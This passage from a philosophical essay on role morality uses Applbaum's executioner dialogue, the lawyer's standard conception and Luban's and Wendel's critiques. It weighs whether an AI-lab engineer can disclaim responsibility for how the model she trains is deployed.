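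*Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* raises a deeper objection, that excluding moral reasons is hard to reconcile with an attractive account of moral motivation and of what makes people praiseworthy. The paper's alternative account uses only first-order reasons, some of which can disable others as well as outweigh them. For instance, when a friend releases someone from a promise, the promise is no longer a reason to do anything. Perhaps Keen's mandate similarly disabled the isotope shortage as a reason for her. It is harder to believe that a confidentiality rule stopped the parents' grief from being any reason for Armani to speak.

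A more practical weakness is that the filtering model gives little general guidance on which considerations a role may exclude. Russell says that defences of a filter typically appeal to structures such as hierarchies, competitions, and arrangements in which one person acts for another, and that the details depend on the role. Joseph Heath has proposed an answer for business based on market efficiency. Without an account like this, people can easily persuade themselves that their job excludes whatever they would rather not consider.

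### An invented example with numbers

Suppose an employee's role gives her reasons of weight 4 for some act, and outside reasons of weight 6 count against it. Nobody can measure reasons this precisely, but the example shows that whether she may do the act can depend on which outside reasons her role excludes.

| Model | Weight excluded | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 0 | 4 against 6 | Forbidden |
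| Shielding | 6 | 4 against 0 | Permitted |
| Filtering, wide | 3 | 4 against 3 | Permitted |
| Filtering, narrow | 1 | 4 against 5 | Forbidden |

In general, the act is permissible when *r* > *o* − *e*, where *r* is the weight of the role's reasons, *o* is the weight of the outside reasons, and *e* is how much of *o* the role excludes. Here *e* must be more than 2. Balancing is the special case in which *e* is 0. Shielding gives the same verdict as setting *e* equal to *o*, although a shielding theorist looks only at the rules, not the weights.

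Russell also mentions a possible extension, based on Stephen Perry's idea of reweighting reasons, in which the holder of a role must give some considerations less weight instead of none. If the employee could halve the weight of all the outside reasons, their total would be 3 and she could go ahead. If she could reduce their weight by only a tenth, the total would be 5.4 and she could not.

The 4 also has to be justified. On Luban's original test, it measures what this particular act does for the institution, so the figure to be weighed may be only 1 even for someone who works for an excellent institution.

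### What each model means for Ruth

On the balancing model, Ruth cannot set the dangers aside. Her job gives her reasons to finish the training run, since the company relies on her, her colleagues have planned around her, and the model may do a lot of good. She must weigh these against the chance that the model will help somebody do something terrible, or do damage by itself. "Others decide deployment" is relevant only as evidence about how likely the harm is, since the risk is lower if the people who decide are careful. She can sensibly tell her friend this, but it is a prediction about her colleagues, and she would have to drop it if they proved careless. Under Luban's test, her job gives her weaker reasons to finish the run if another engineer could easily take over, because her refusal would then do little damage to the lab's mission. But her refusal would also prevent little harm, so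 being replaceable doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken her case for finishing.

A shield would give Ruth everything she wants, provided the company is legitimate and the rules of her role reserve deployment for others. But Dare's argument for lawyers does not carry over easily to her case. He defends public procedures that help a divided society live together, whereas a lab's division of tasks is a private arrangement, and the people its model might harm had no say in it. One company's job description is also not the kind of public, uniform code he has in mind.

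Ruth would do better to claim a filter, and part of one is plausible. She can probably disregard her own opinions about pricing, the product's name or its release month. But her defence needs a filter that also excludes the prospect of serious harm to outsiders, and even some very demanding roles do not exclude that. Jeremy's duty to obey does not exclude his reason not to torture. A defence lawyer's duty of confidentiality, which kept Armani silent in front of grieving parents, now has an exception for preventing reasonably certain death. Ruth could fairly say that harm from her model is far from reasonably certain. That makes the possible harm a weaker reason, but it still counts unless something excludes it.

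If her job does exclude it, the exclusion is still probably a permission, like Naylor's, because nobody orders Ruth to disregard what the model may do. She can ask about the release plans, object to them, request a transfer or resign. In the invented example, a permission to exclude 3 would permit her to go ahead, but her friend could still hold all 6 against her and call her callous. She could not answer that criticism by saying "My job is to build the model", since she was free to care while doing that job. The company could try to turn the permission into a duty by forbidding its engineers to act on such worries. Ruth would then be in a position more like Armani's, but without an accused person's right to a defence as a reason to accept it.

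Keen is the most appealing precedent for Ruth, because she too said a large moral question was for others to answer. But her narrow mandate protected safety, which Russell thinks other decision-makers are prone to overlook or underrate. The builder's claim sets safety aside. Keen's nearest counterpart at a lab would be a head of evaluations who refuses to pass a model that has failed its safety tests, however useful it would be, and tells the leadership that they must answer for it if they overrule her.

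The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks, because patients needed the isotopes and Keen was setting their health aside. Her refusal is defensible because Parliament took the question up openly, with the information it needed and the power to overrule her, within about four weeks of the shutdown. Russell says the case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly, because the moral division of labour, in which different people attend to different considerations and together cover them all, would then have broken down. Keen's refusal also left the reactor shut while Parliament decided, whereas once Ruth finishes her work, the model exists and may do damage while the leadership is still deciding.

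## Applbaum's case against permissions created by roles

A filter would help Ruth most, but only if her company can give her one. Applbaum, whom Russell counts among the balancing theorists, argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be morally prohibited".

Applbaum introduces the problem with two imaginary countries. In Badland everybody is selfish and crafty. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. The people of neighbouring Roland have the same motives, but each appoints a trustee and acts as trustee for somebody else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono, because she owes Arista the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that lets Bono get rid of his poisons quickly,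 despite the risk to Comity's health. Bono gets Comity out of her debt to Arista. The people of Roland suffer the same injuries as those of Badland, yet they pride themselves on their virtue. The problem of hired hands, as Applbaum calls it, is how someone can have an obligation to do for a client what would be wrong if she did it for herself.

### The executioner of Paris

Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson executioner of Paris, and Sanson served the old regime for decades. He kept his post during the Revolution and guillotined the king in January 1793. After that he worked for whichever faction held power, often executing the people who had been giving him orders. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the case, *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*, nobody threatened to prosecute him for this work. He gave expert opinions, asked his superiors to clarify their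 instructions, and admitted that only "the desire of gain" leads anyone into the trade.

In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) imagines an argument between the executioner Sanson and Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a chronicler of Parisian life. Mercier first objects that Sanson kills people for pay, as an assassin does. Sanson replies that lawyers, doctors and soldiers are also paid, and that his profession has high ethical and technical standards, which other executioners are best placed to judge. Mercier wants a reason that would persuade someone who is not an executioner.

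Sanson argues that Mercier accepts capital punishment, and that if law is to rule, the tribunal must pass sentence and the executioner must carry it out. An executioner who let his own opinion of the sentences interfere would "substitute arbitrariness for the rule of law". Sanson also asks how obeying the law can make him bad when whatever it requires is good. Mercier denies that everything the law requires is good. He adds that the law requires executions but does not require anyone to become an executioner, and he wonders what kind of person would choose to.

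Sanson calls it incoherent to approve of executions and condemn the man who performs them. Mercier disagrees, since citizens merely benefit from the killing while Sanson builds a career on it. Sanson replies that the citizens must share any blame, because he acts in their name, for their benefit and at their direction. Mercier answers that perhaps capital punishment is wrong after all, because it turns men into killers. Sanson points out that Mercier accepts killing in self-defence and in war, and so cannot object to killing as such.

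Mercier next objects that Sanson kills for any boss and that following orders does not absolve him. Sanson denies being a mere instrument. He says he serves social order, which requires the state to keep its monopoly on violence, and that he would quit if the state became so unstable that carrying out its orders no longer produced stability. Without him, he argues, there would be vigilantes. For the same reason, he would execute an innocent person whom an authorised court had condemned. He adds that many vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, but only he could *execute* him.

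Mercier concludes that if a good executioner has to be a bad man, nobody should be a good executioner. Sanson agrees that there are professions nobody should take up, but thinks a person should judge the whole life in a role, not each act it requires. Mercier then asks for something smaller, that Sanson sometimes decline to execute someone, without ever killing on his own initiative. Sanson replies that if he refused whenever he disagreed with the court, then whenever he went ahead he would be killing someone he had personally condemned, and that would make him a hired assassin.

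Applbaum finds these arguments strikingly similar to those of politicians, bureaucrats, lawyers, executives and journalists, and he means the resemblance to unsettle those professions. He distinguishes Sanson from Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer whose official jargon, in Hannah Arendt's account, went with an inability to think from anyone else's standpoint. Sanson's role did not disguise the nature of his acts, and his notoriety obliged him to explain himself. Ruth is under less pressure to confront what she does, because she watches a graph of the model's prediction errors and strangers do not ask her to account for her work.

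She also cannot use Sanson's final answer. Suppose she declines one training run because the planned safety tests look inadequate, but works on the next. Her selectiveness does not turn the second run into something worse, and if anything makes it easier to defend.

### Six pairs of claims

Applbaum sorts the usual defences into pairs, using the example of a candidate and a campaign strategist who smear an opponent. He writes that the first claim in each pair may be true but does not justify much, while the second would justify much but is false and does not follow from the first. He thinks the defences offered in other adversary professions are no better. Here is how the pairs might sound at a lab.

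| Pair | The first claim | The second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation / consent | "Everyone knows these models are risky." | "The people at risk have agreed to it." |
| Rules of the game / fair play | "The rules allow us to train it." | "Fairness to the players makes it morally permissible." |
| Net benefit / Pareto superiority | "It will do more good than harm." | "Nobody will be worse off on balance, and some will be better off." |
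| No difference / self-defeat | "If I don't build it, someone else will." | "If I don't build it, someone else will build something worse." |
| Role obligation / moral obligation | "My job requires me to finish the run." | "Morality requires me to do what my job requires." |
| Selflessness / person neutrality | "I shouldn't let my own interests affect my work." | "I shouldn't let my moral judgements affect it either." |

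People can expect a harm without agreeing to it, as when someone parks on a street full of thieves. Applbaum also considers tacit consent, and finds that arguments from consent either fail to justify sharp tactics or need strict conditions that real practices rarely meet. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may have consented to some bad answers, but she has hardly consented to an attack on her hospital's computers by someone else's copy of the model. A person who has never used a chatbot has not consented to either.

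The third pair is total net benefit and benefit to each person. Suppose a model saves ten lives for every death it causes. The net benefit is large, but the person who dies is not better off. Applbaum thinks that a justification must offer each burdened person a reason she would accept if she were reasonable, and a large net benefit is unlikely to be such a reason. He concedes that if straightforward consequentialism is the correct moral theory, there is no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits equal its burdens. Consequentialists will therefore find much of his case unpersuasive.

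A defender of the lab might argue that, before anyone knows who will live or die, each person is ten times as likely to be saved as killed, so perhaps everyone gains. This argument works only if the same people get the benefits and the risks. An eighty-year-old cancer patient stands to gain much more from medical research than a healthy child does, but a disaster that killed everyone would kill the child too.

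Applbaum tests the fifth pair on the Watergate affair. In October 1973 President Nixon set out to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding his tapes. Some officials refused to carry out the order and one obeyed. Applbaum concludes that, on plausible assumptions, those who obeyed violated political liberties without justification, even though their role required obedience. He reaches this conclusion after examining several versions of the argument that all the officials did right because a divided government needs both people who check the president and people who obey him.

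British civil servants often defend the second half of the sixth pair. They hold that officials should set aside their substantive moral objections as well as their self-interest, so that it makes no difference who occupies the post. Applbaum compares them with the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who sees his service in a similar way. Applbaum argues that public servants cannot avoid judging whether a policy is just and legitimate, and that these judgements will sometimes justify disobedience. Ruth could easily move from setting aside her self-interest to setting aside her moral objections. It is admirable for her to ignore her stock options when she reports a problem with a training run. Ignoring her belief that the run is dangerous would also mean keeping herself out of her work, but the people at risk would not want her to do that.

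### "Someone else would build it"

The fourth pair is probably the one that lab staff use most, and people often treat its two halves as one. The first half is that Ruth is replaceable. Even if true, this gives the people she endangers no reason to accept what she does. A pickpocket in a crowded station could truthfully say that another thief would have taken the wallet within the hour. Replaceability affects how much she should sacrifice, since giving up a career to achieve nothing is a lot to ask, but it does not show that the work is permissible.

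"Someone else will build something worse" is a better argument, and Applbaum takes arguments of this form seriously. He allows that it can be permissible to break a constraint against harming people when it is self-defeating, meaning roughly that keeping it would lead to more of the harm it forbids. He doubts that adversary professions usually meet this condition. Sanson made the same kind of argument when he said that vigilantes would replace him.

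However, the replacement in the first half is another engineer at Ruth's company, while in the second it is a less careful company. The two halves also tend to undermine each other. If an equally skilled colleague will take over Ruth's run next week, her departure barely slows her company down, so the careless rival gains almost nothing. And if her departure would let the rival win, her company cannot replace her.

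Some invented figures illustrate what the better argument requires. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if Ruth's company reaches some level of capability first and 8 percent if its rival does. If her whole team resigned, the rival's chance of winning might rise by 20 percentage points. That would raise the risk by 0.6 percentage points (0.2 × 3), which counts in favour of staying. But suppose competition from her company also makes the rival hurry, which adds a full percentage point to the risk whoever wins. If the team's resignation ended the hurry, it would lower the risk by 0.4 points overall. Whether "someone else will build something worse" justifies anything depends on facts like these, which the people who rely on it seldom know.

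Even when the argument succeeds, it does not support the builder's claim. Ruth's company is the safer one only if it tests and releases its models more carefully than its rival does. An engineer who defends her work on that ground is relying on how her company deploys its models, so she can't also say that deployment is for others to worry about.

### What a job description can and cannot change

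Applbaum's objection to the fifth pair rests on a view he calls practice positivism. He argues that the rules of a role or an institution can differ from what they ought to be, so nothing guarantees that they are morally good. Some roles, such as Sanson's, may even need a bad person to fill them well, he suggests.

A role may demand too little, as in Applbaum's example of the health maintenance organisation, a type of American insurer that also organises its members' medical care. If being a doctor simply meant putting the patient first, such a company could not employ doctors on other terms. On Applbaum's view it can, because it can change the role. Critics then need a moral argument against the new arrangement rather than a definition of "doctor". A role may also seem to permit too much, when somebody takes on an obligation to comply with a bad role.

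A lab can likewise define a job that does not include considering deployment. Ruth could truthfully say that this was her job, but she would still bear the burden of proof that Wasserstrom put on defenders of special roles. Her critics need a moral argument too. They cannot refute her by saying that a *real* engineer cares about what happens to her products.

Some professionals try to avoid having to argue that their role permits a wrong by redescribing what they do. They say that lawyering isn't lying because it is zealous advocacy. If that were right, there would be no wrong for the role to permit. A related approach is to redescribe the actor, by saying that the office, rather than the person who holds it, performs the nasty acts. Applbaum calls this the "no-hands solution".

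Applbaum (1998), in *Are Lawyers Liars?*, replies that the practice of lawyering itself misdescribes what lawyers do. An act can have many true descriptions, and a practice that adds one does not remove the others. A lawyer engaged in advocacy may also be trying to make people believe something she thinks false, and that description would fit her act even if there were no courts. Applbaum mentions the Florentine strappado, which was still torture even though it had its own procedure, with rules about how high victims could be hoisted by the arms.

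Some readers objected that lawyers' own rules already forbid dishonesty. Applbaum answers that the rules redescribe some deception so that it doesn't count as dishonesty. The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit false statements of *material* fact, but the commentary says that a negotiator's estimates of price and stated intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements. Applbaum asks why anyone then bothers to make them. He concludes that lawyers are "not Liars®", as the profession defines the term, but "might still be liars" in the ordinary sense.

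A lab could do something similar with the word "deployment". If its policy used the word only for public release, a model that ran all day on the company's own systems would not count as deployed, even though what it did could still harm people outside the company. Staff who left the deployment decision to others could truthfully say that nobody had made it yet.

"I only train models" is likewise true, but so are other descriptions of what Ruth does. Those are harder to identify than in the lawyer's case, because the lawyer does the deceiving herself, while managers, customers and criminals may all make their own choices between Ruth's work and any injury. It would be a stretch, then, to describe her training run as breaking into a hospital's computers. "Making something that may endanger people" fits better, and it remains true whatever her job title is. Applbaum's case therefore applies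 to her, though it supports a less serious accusation than the one he makes against lawyers.

### Rules that define the act

The best philosophical support for redescription comes from Rawls (1955). *Two Concepts of Rules* distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. In Rawls's example, a boy asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday, and the father says that J robbed a bank and was found guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. Judges answer questions about particular cases, while legislators answer questions about the practice. A judge who sentenced people according to what would benefit society would not be doing a judge's job.

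Rawls distinguishes two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, rules are generalizations about what has usually turned out best, and anyone may set one aside when it seems wrong for the case. On the practice conception, rules define an activity with offices, moves and penalties, and some acts, such as stealing a base in baseball, cannot exist without them. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole must be joking. He may argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but Rawls says he is then acting as a reformer rather than a player.

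On this view, Sanson is right about Robespierre. Execution exists only within a practice, so a mob can only kill, and an executioner who chooses which sentences to carry out is no longer acting as an executioner. But Rawls also lists things people can do whether or not there is a game, such as throwing a ball, running and swinging a piece of wood. Applbaum's argument requires only that such acts exist. A pitcher who aims at the batter's head has thrown a hard ball at a person, even if the throw also counts as a pitch under the rules. Training a neural network is more like throwing a ball than stealing a base, because a hobbyist with enough computers could do it without an employer.

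A defender of roles can concede Applbaum's point about descriptions and still use Rawls against him. Dare (2016), in *Robust Role-Obligation*, cites Rawls's essay, and his earlier defence of the lawyer's role suggests how the argument could go. The defender can admit that the lawyer deceives but question whether she is entitled to decide, case by case, when to play her part. Rawls says that someone who promises gives up the right to weigh the case on its merits later, since the point of promising is to settle the future in advance. Dare says something similar of citizens who adopt public procedures because their private judgements conflict. On this view, when Mercier asks Sanson to decline occasionally, he is asking him to take back a decision that the community has deliberately removed from individuals.

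This is a good reply on behalf of judges, and perhaps of lawyers, but it still leaves them with something to explain. Dare himself insists that ethics requires us to be able to explain our reasons to others. He is arguing against Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who liken moral experts to drivers acting on instinct. Legal ethicists disagree about how much explanation is needed. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, the first generation tended to agree with Applbaum that roles and professional rules do not excuse lawyers from justifying themselves in ordinary moral terms, while the second generation took a different approach.

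Rawls's argument helps Ruth less than it helps lawyers. He holds that citing a practice's rules is "to no avail" when someone challenges the practice itself, and her friend's question is at least partly about the practice. He also tests a practice by spelling out the powers it gives people, as with his imagined practice of "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent man whenever they think it would serve society. Telishment looks indefensible once we ask who would check the officials and how anyone could trust a conviction again. A practice in which engineers build whatever the leadership wants, and never ask what it is for, would have to pass the same test. Finally, Rawls allows a person to break a promise if keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, and he thinks utilitarians would want every practice to allow that defence. This bears on Ruth's case because her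 friend is asking about severe consequences.

### Where fair play permits harm

Applbaum thinks that roles and games can make a difference. He finds the most promising argument for permitting some deceptive, coercive and even violent practices in the principle of fair play, which says that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* compares the principle with consent, since both create special obligations and rights between particular people because of how they have dealt with one another. Philosophers normally use the principle to show that someone has an obligation, but Applbaum uses it to show that someone has a permission.

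In poker, for example, a player who has been winning by bluffing cannot complain when somebody bluffs her, because she would be keeping the benefits of the game and refusing its burdens. Her opponents may deceive her at the table, though not when they sell her a car the next day. This permission depends on what she has willingly taken from the other players, not on the rules alone. Applbaum works out necessary and sufficient conditions for such permissions, and asks which games in business, law and politics meet them.

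Competition between labs might partly meet these conditions. A company that has benefited from hiring its rivals' researchers can hardly complain when they hire its own, or when they beat it to a release. A recruiter or salesperson at a lab could say, with some justification, that fair play permits conduct that would be unkind among friends. But the people Ruth's friend has in mind are mostly not part of this competition. Some of them use AI and benefit from it, but using a product is not the same as joining a scheme whose members may endanger one another. Others get no benefit from AI for which they could fairly be asked to bear a burden in return.

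## Lawyers' freedom from blame for their clients, and whether engineers can claim it

Applbaum asks lawyers what permits them to do things that would otherwise be wrong. Many lawyers would reply that they need no permission, because the client is responsible for any wrong. Heffernan (1986), in *The Moral Accountability of Advocates*, finds that opinion among lawyers has mostly favoured this reply for more than two centuries. In 1861 James Fitzjames Stephen argued that nobody should blame an advocate for winning a prosecution brought from vile motives, since nobody blames the judge who passes sentence. Ten years later an English judge, Baron Bramwell, imagined a client telling his counsel, "I want your advocacy, not your judgment."

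A lab's leadership could say much the same to Ruth about her engineering. If the lawyers' reply is sound and applies to her, she does not need to look for a permission.

### The standard conception of the lawyer's role

The modern version of the reply comes from a 1978 article by Murray Schwartz, who held that an advocate who keeps to the profession's rules is "neither legally, professionally, nor morally accountable for the means used or the ends achieved". Legal ethicists combined this principle of nonaccountability with two others and called the result the standard conception. Wendel (2025) sets out all three in *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, an excerpt from his book *Canceling Lawyers* (2024) with an interview. Partisanship requires a lawyer to pursue her client's objectives zealously, however much this harms third parties. Neutrality forbids her to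 hold back because she disapproves of those objectives or worries about the people they affect. Nonaccountability protects her from moral criticism for following the other two.

One of Luban's examples shows how partisanship, neutrality and nonaccountability work together. A wealthy man owed five thousand dollars to an old friend and former employee, and his lawyer got him out of paying by pointing out that the legal deadline for suing had passed. A partisan lawyer raises the deadline because it will win the case. Being neutral, she does so even if she thinks her client ought to pay. If the friend then tells her she should be ashamed, she is entitled to ignore him under the principle of nonaccountability.

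Schwartz compared his principle to a demurrer, a plea that there is no case to answer even if everything alleged is true, so the principle is not a justification. Heffernan explains that holding people accountable for something means saying that others can fairly ask them to justify their conduct. A person who denies being accountable refuses that request. This refusal is the third thing Ruth might mean when she says that others decide deployment.

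Schwartz granted this immunity to advocates but denied it to lawyers doing other work. The restriction makes sense because an opponent attacks an advocate's case and a judge may then reject it. A lawyer who structures a deal or drafts a contract usually faces neither. Nobody argues against Ruth's training run in front of a judge before it starts, so her work looks more like drafting a contract than arguing a case, and she would be answerable for it even under Schwartz's principle.

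### Friendship, autonomy and the adversary system

Other defenders gave reasons that might apply more widely. Charles Fried's article "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976) describes the lawyer as a "special purpose friend". People may spend time and care on their friends without first asking whether a stranger needs them more. In Fried's words, "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and bestow it where we like (quoted in Kennedy 2025). This explains why a lawyer may work hard for an unsavoury client while worthier people go without, but not why she may injure someone on his behalf, since friendship doesn't ordinarily license that.

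Heffernan quotes a separate argument that Fried made about the injuries. A lawyer who lies to a judge or humiliates a witness commits a personal wrong. A lawyer who uses a filing deadline to defeat a just claim does something that has no meaning outside the legal system, which created the deadline and set its effects. Fried calls the resulting wrong "wholly institutional" and absolves the lawyer. Heffernan disagrees because he thinks people are accountable for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their decisions, and the lawyer can foresee that the old friend will lose his money. Even if Fried's argument worked, Ruth could not use it, because training a neural network, like throwing a ball, has effects whether or not any institution recognises it.

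Stephen Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, defends the standard view by appealing to individual autonomy, equality and diversity. The law lets people form companies, write wills and make contracts, but it is too complicated for most of them to use alone. If lawyers help only with projects they approve of, a person's legal freedom depends on the conscience of whichever lawyer he can find. *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, a more recent defence of lawyers as "amoral technicians", adds that this role lets them perfect their craft without also having to study moral epistemology.

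Pepper recognised that economic inequality is a problem for his argument, since people can only exercise this freedom if they can pay for it. Robert Gordon notes in his Jotwell review of Wendel's book that about 80 percent of parties to civil litigation have no lawyer, and that most of them are debtors or tenants facing eviction. Lawyers' zealous service to their clients is harder to defend when the opposing party can't afford a lawyer.

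Monroe Freedman, the best-known champion of aggressive advocacy, based his defence of it on the adversary system. Wendel (2006) collects his reasons in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics*. Freedman argued that contests between advocates are a good way to find the truth, and that they protect individual rights and dignity. He also argued that lawyers need independence from the state and room for creative arguments that may change the law, and that vulnerable clients must be able to talk without fearing that their lawyers will report them. He concluded that once a lawyer has taken a client, nobody should criticise her on moral grounds for using unsavoury but lawful tactics.

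Freedman did not extend this protection to the choice of client. In 1993 he publicly challenged Michael Tigar to justify representing John Demjanjuk, whom the authorities accused of being the concentration camp guard "Ivan the Terrible", and Tigar answered in print. Wendel finds the combination unstable. He asks why ordinary morality should govern the decision to take the case if the values of the legal system justify the tactics. The difference may be that a client who already depends on a lawyer has a claim on her that a stranger lacks. On that reading, Ruth would have to justify joining the lab, and probably each new project she could have turned down.

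### Luban's reply

Luban calls the appeal to all these benefits the "adversary system excuse", and argues in *Lawyers and Justice* that it excuses very little. Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, a critical response to Luban's later work, summarises his argument. Lawyers in adversary proceedings often obscure the truth. They press for advantages that exceed their clients' rights and infringe other people's. Judges and opposing counsel are supposed to correct for each lawyer's bias, but lawyers can manipulate this check too. Americans' long experience with the system shows that they accept it, but doesn't show that it is morally good. The only remaining justification is that the system exists, seems to do about as good a job as any other, and would be hard to replace.

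Wasserman points out that the result of Luban's four-step test is only as strong as its weakest step, which here is the justification of the institution itself. Because that justification is so weak, Luban concludes that the adversary system can excuse only slight moral wrongs.

Luban makes an exception for criminal defence, which has a different purpose. Edmundson (1990), in *Lawyers' Justice*, traces the exception to the classical liberal idea that the state is the greatest danger to its citizens. Because the state can imprison people, we deliberately overprotect the accused, even when the result is less just. Confidentiality is part of this protection. Without it, an accused person might have to give up either an effective defence or the right not to incriminate himself. A civil case also involves an injured person, and Luban thinks it absurd to value the injurer's honour above the victim's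 injury.

Luban extends the exception to other weak clients who face powerful institutions, including private ones. It does not cover Ruth, because she uses her skill for one of the powerful institutions, and the people who might need overprotecting are outside it.

Edmundson thinks Luban distinguishes too sharply between criminal and civil cases. Civil courts also keep the peace, and they can do so only if each party feels that her lawyer fought as hard as she would have fought herself. Liberals believe that people have rights against one another as well as against the state, so the political reasons that favour zeal in criminal cases may favour it in civil ones. This is a serious objection on behalf of civil lawyers, but it has no obvious counterpart for engineers, because a training run doesn't resolve a dispute between parties.

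Luban proposes replacing the standard conception with moral activism, in which a lawyer shares responsibility for her client's aims. If she thinks them unjust, she says so, tries to change the client's mind, and refuses or withdraws if she fails. In extreme cases she may do what the client would regard as betrayal. Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows an example from Applbaum to explain why the role doesn't cancel her other duties. Someone playing baseball on a vacant lot hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The rules of baseball are complete in themselves and have no concept of trespass, but the batter still owes the neighbour for the glass. Applbaum invents another game, "acidball", which adds a rule that playing it dissolves all such debts, but nobody can acquire that immunity just by deciding to play.

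William Simon also rejects the standard conception, but he relies less on the lawyer's private conscience. Simon (2012) makes justice the basic test of legal ethics, and objects that libertarian defenders of zeal take an implausibly narrow view of the legal limits on what clients may pursue. By justice he largely means what the law requires when read in light of its purposes, so a lawyer who declines to exploit a loophole can say she is being faithful to the law. He has also urged Luban to pay more attention to the organisations in which lawyers work, and recommends that lawyers discuss hard choices with others.

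### Whether activism makes lawyers the judges of their clients

George Sharswood, a nineteenth-century American authority on legal ethics, wrote that a lawyer who turns away a case as unjust "usurps the functions of both judge and jury". Spaulding's version of the objection begins with the point that people in a diverse society disagree about which moral code is the ordinary one. Luban says that a serious moral obligation overrides a professional one, and Spaulding asks, "Whose view of seriousness counts?" It could be the lawyer's, the client's, or that of the people who might be harmed.

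Luban answers that the lawyer should act on her own moral beliefs, because she is the one deciding what to do. Otherwise she must act on someone else's, usually her client's, and those are no more certain than hers. He also doubts that people disagree about morality as deeply as his critics suppose. People have very different ideals of a good life, but nearly all agree that pain, imprisonment and the loss of one's family are terrible. Lawyers defending the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that sterilised thousands of women, questioned plaintiffs in detail about their sex lives to frighten them into dropping their suits. Luban suspects that an executive who approves such a tactic knows how nasty it is and simply wants to win.

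Spaulding's second argument is harder to answer. Lawyers almost never have complete information, and later revelations may overturn their moral verdict on a client. If they often acted on such verdicts, clients would learn to keep them out of important decisions. But if lawyers overrode their role only in grave cases, Spaulding says, Luban would hardly be criticising the role, because lawyers may already turn away clients they find objectionable. Luban can accept most of this. He holds that only serious reasons defeat lawyers' professional obligations, because clients rely on lawyers to keep them. Under his view, though, a lawyer who goes ahead could no longer say that the decision wasn't hers.

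### Answerable without being a wrongdoer

Recent debate has moved from what lawyers may do to what they must be ready to explain. Wendel opens with a dispute inside Cravath, Swaine & Moore, an elite New York law firm. In 1997 Credit Suisse asked the firm for "strategic advice" about the bank's part in laundering gold looted by Nazi Germany. Twelve associates, who are salaried junior lawyers, wrote a memo to the partners arguing that the firm could not both represent the bank in this matter and "do the justice we are all obliged to do" to the victims and survivors.

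The associates feared that the firm would help the bank limit the cost of the scandal, and they thought decent people shouldn't do that. They did not allege that the firm would break the law or any professional rule. Somebody leaked the memo, and journalists reported much soul-searching and some anger at the firm. Wendel takes the soul-searching as evidence that even lawyers don't treat nonaccountability as settled. If they did, the partners could have answered the memo in one sentence. During apartheid, a similar protest by associates had led another firm, Covington & Burling, to reconsider representing South African Airways.

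Wendel concludes that lawyers are accountable for the clients they represent, but he distinguishes being accountable from being a wrongdoer. Someone who is accountable must have a justification that others could accept, and be prepared to offer it. Criminal defence lawyers usually have a very good one, and they can give it without revealing a client's secrets by appealing to fair trials, the power of the state, or the conditions in prisons.

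A general justification for a kind of work may not explain why a particular person chose to do it. When Ronald Sullivan, a Harvard law professor, joined the defence of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, he answered critics by citing the right to counsel. According to Wendel, they already accepted that right and wanted to know why Sullivan, a civil rights lawyer and champion of the underdog, had chosen this case. Ruth's friend might likewise accept that somebody will train large models, and be asking why a person who worries about them has chosen to do it.

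Wendel's own position is milder than his attack on nonaccountability suggests. He sees the law of a reasonably democratic country as a provisional settlement of disputes about justice, so the arguable legality of a client's conduct is usually a good enough reason to help. In 2006 he wanted to limit lawyers' moral discretion more tightly than anyone would tolerate in ordinary life. *Lawyer Shaming* (Wendel 2022) treats professional norms as weighty but not exclusionary, a view closer to the balancing model. Gordon observes that Wendel rejects the profession's standard response but reaches a pretty similar conclusion.

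Luban (2026), in *Accountability for Lawyers and Lawyer-Bashers*, accepts Wendel's main claim, assuming the lawyer had a choice of client, and adds that critics have duties too. Wendel leans towards the view that only members of the affected community may call a lawyer to account. Luban thinks any member of the public may, if they first find out the facts. He thinks critics must check more the wider their audience, from very little when grumbling to a few friends to a great deal when denouncing a lawyer all over social media. Careless blame can be dangerous. The Law Gazette's *Canceling Lawyers*, a British review of Wendel's book, recalls that police warned some immigration lawyers to take extra security measures when far-right groups threatened their firms.

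By this standard, Ruth's friend needs almost no research to ask her a question in private. A stranger who wanted to name Ruth online as a danger to humanity would first have to learn what she does and what she has objected to. The dispute about who may ask matters less in Ruth's case than in a lawyer's, because the community that a frontier model may affect includes almost everyone.

Luban and Wendel also disagree about how much of a joint effort each participant must answer for. Wendel defends the large law firms that filed non-frivolous lawsuits for Donald Trump's campaign after the 2020 election, and distinguishes them from the lawyers who filed outlandish ones. Luban views all the suits together, as an assault on democracy. If Luban is right, professionals can't always defend respectable work by describing it in isolation, and an engineer's defense that "I only chose the training data"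 would be incomplete.

### What the lawyers' own rules permit

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes, give nonaccountability less support than lawyers sometimes suggest. Under Rule 1.2(b), representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's "political, economic, social or moral views or activities". But a person can be responsible for helping with a plan without endorsing it. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has said he will stab someone with it may share responsibility for the stabbing, even if he disapproves of it. The ABA also states in its introduction that the rules do not "exhaust the moral and ethical considerations that should inform a lawyer".

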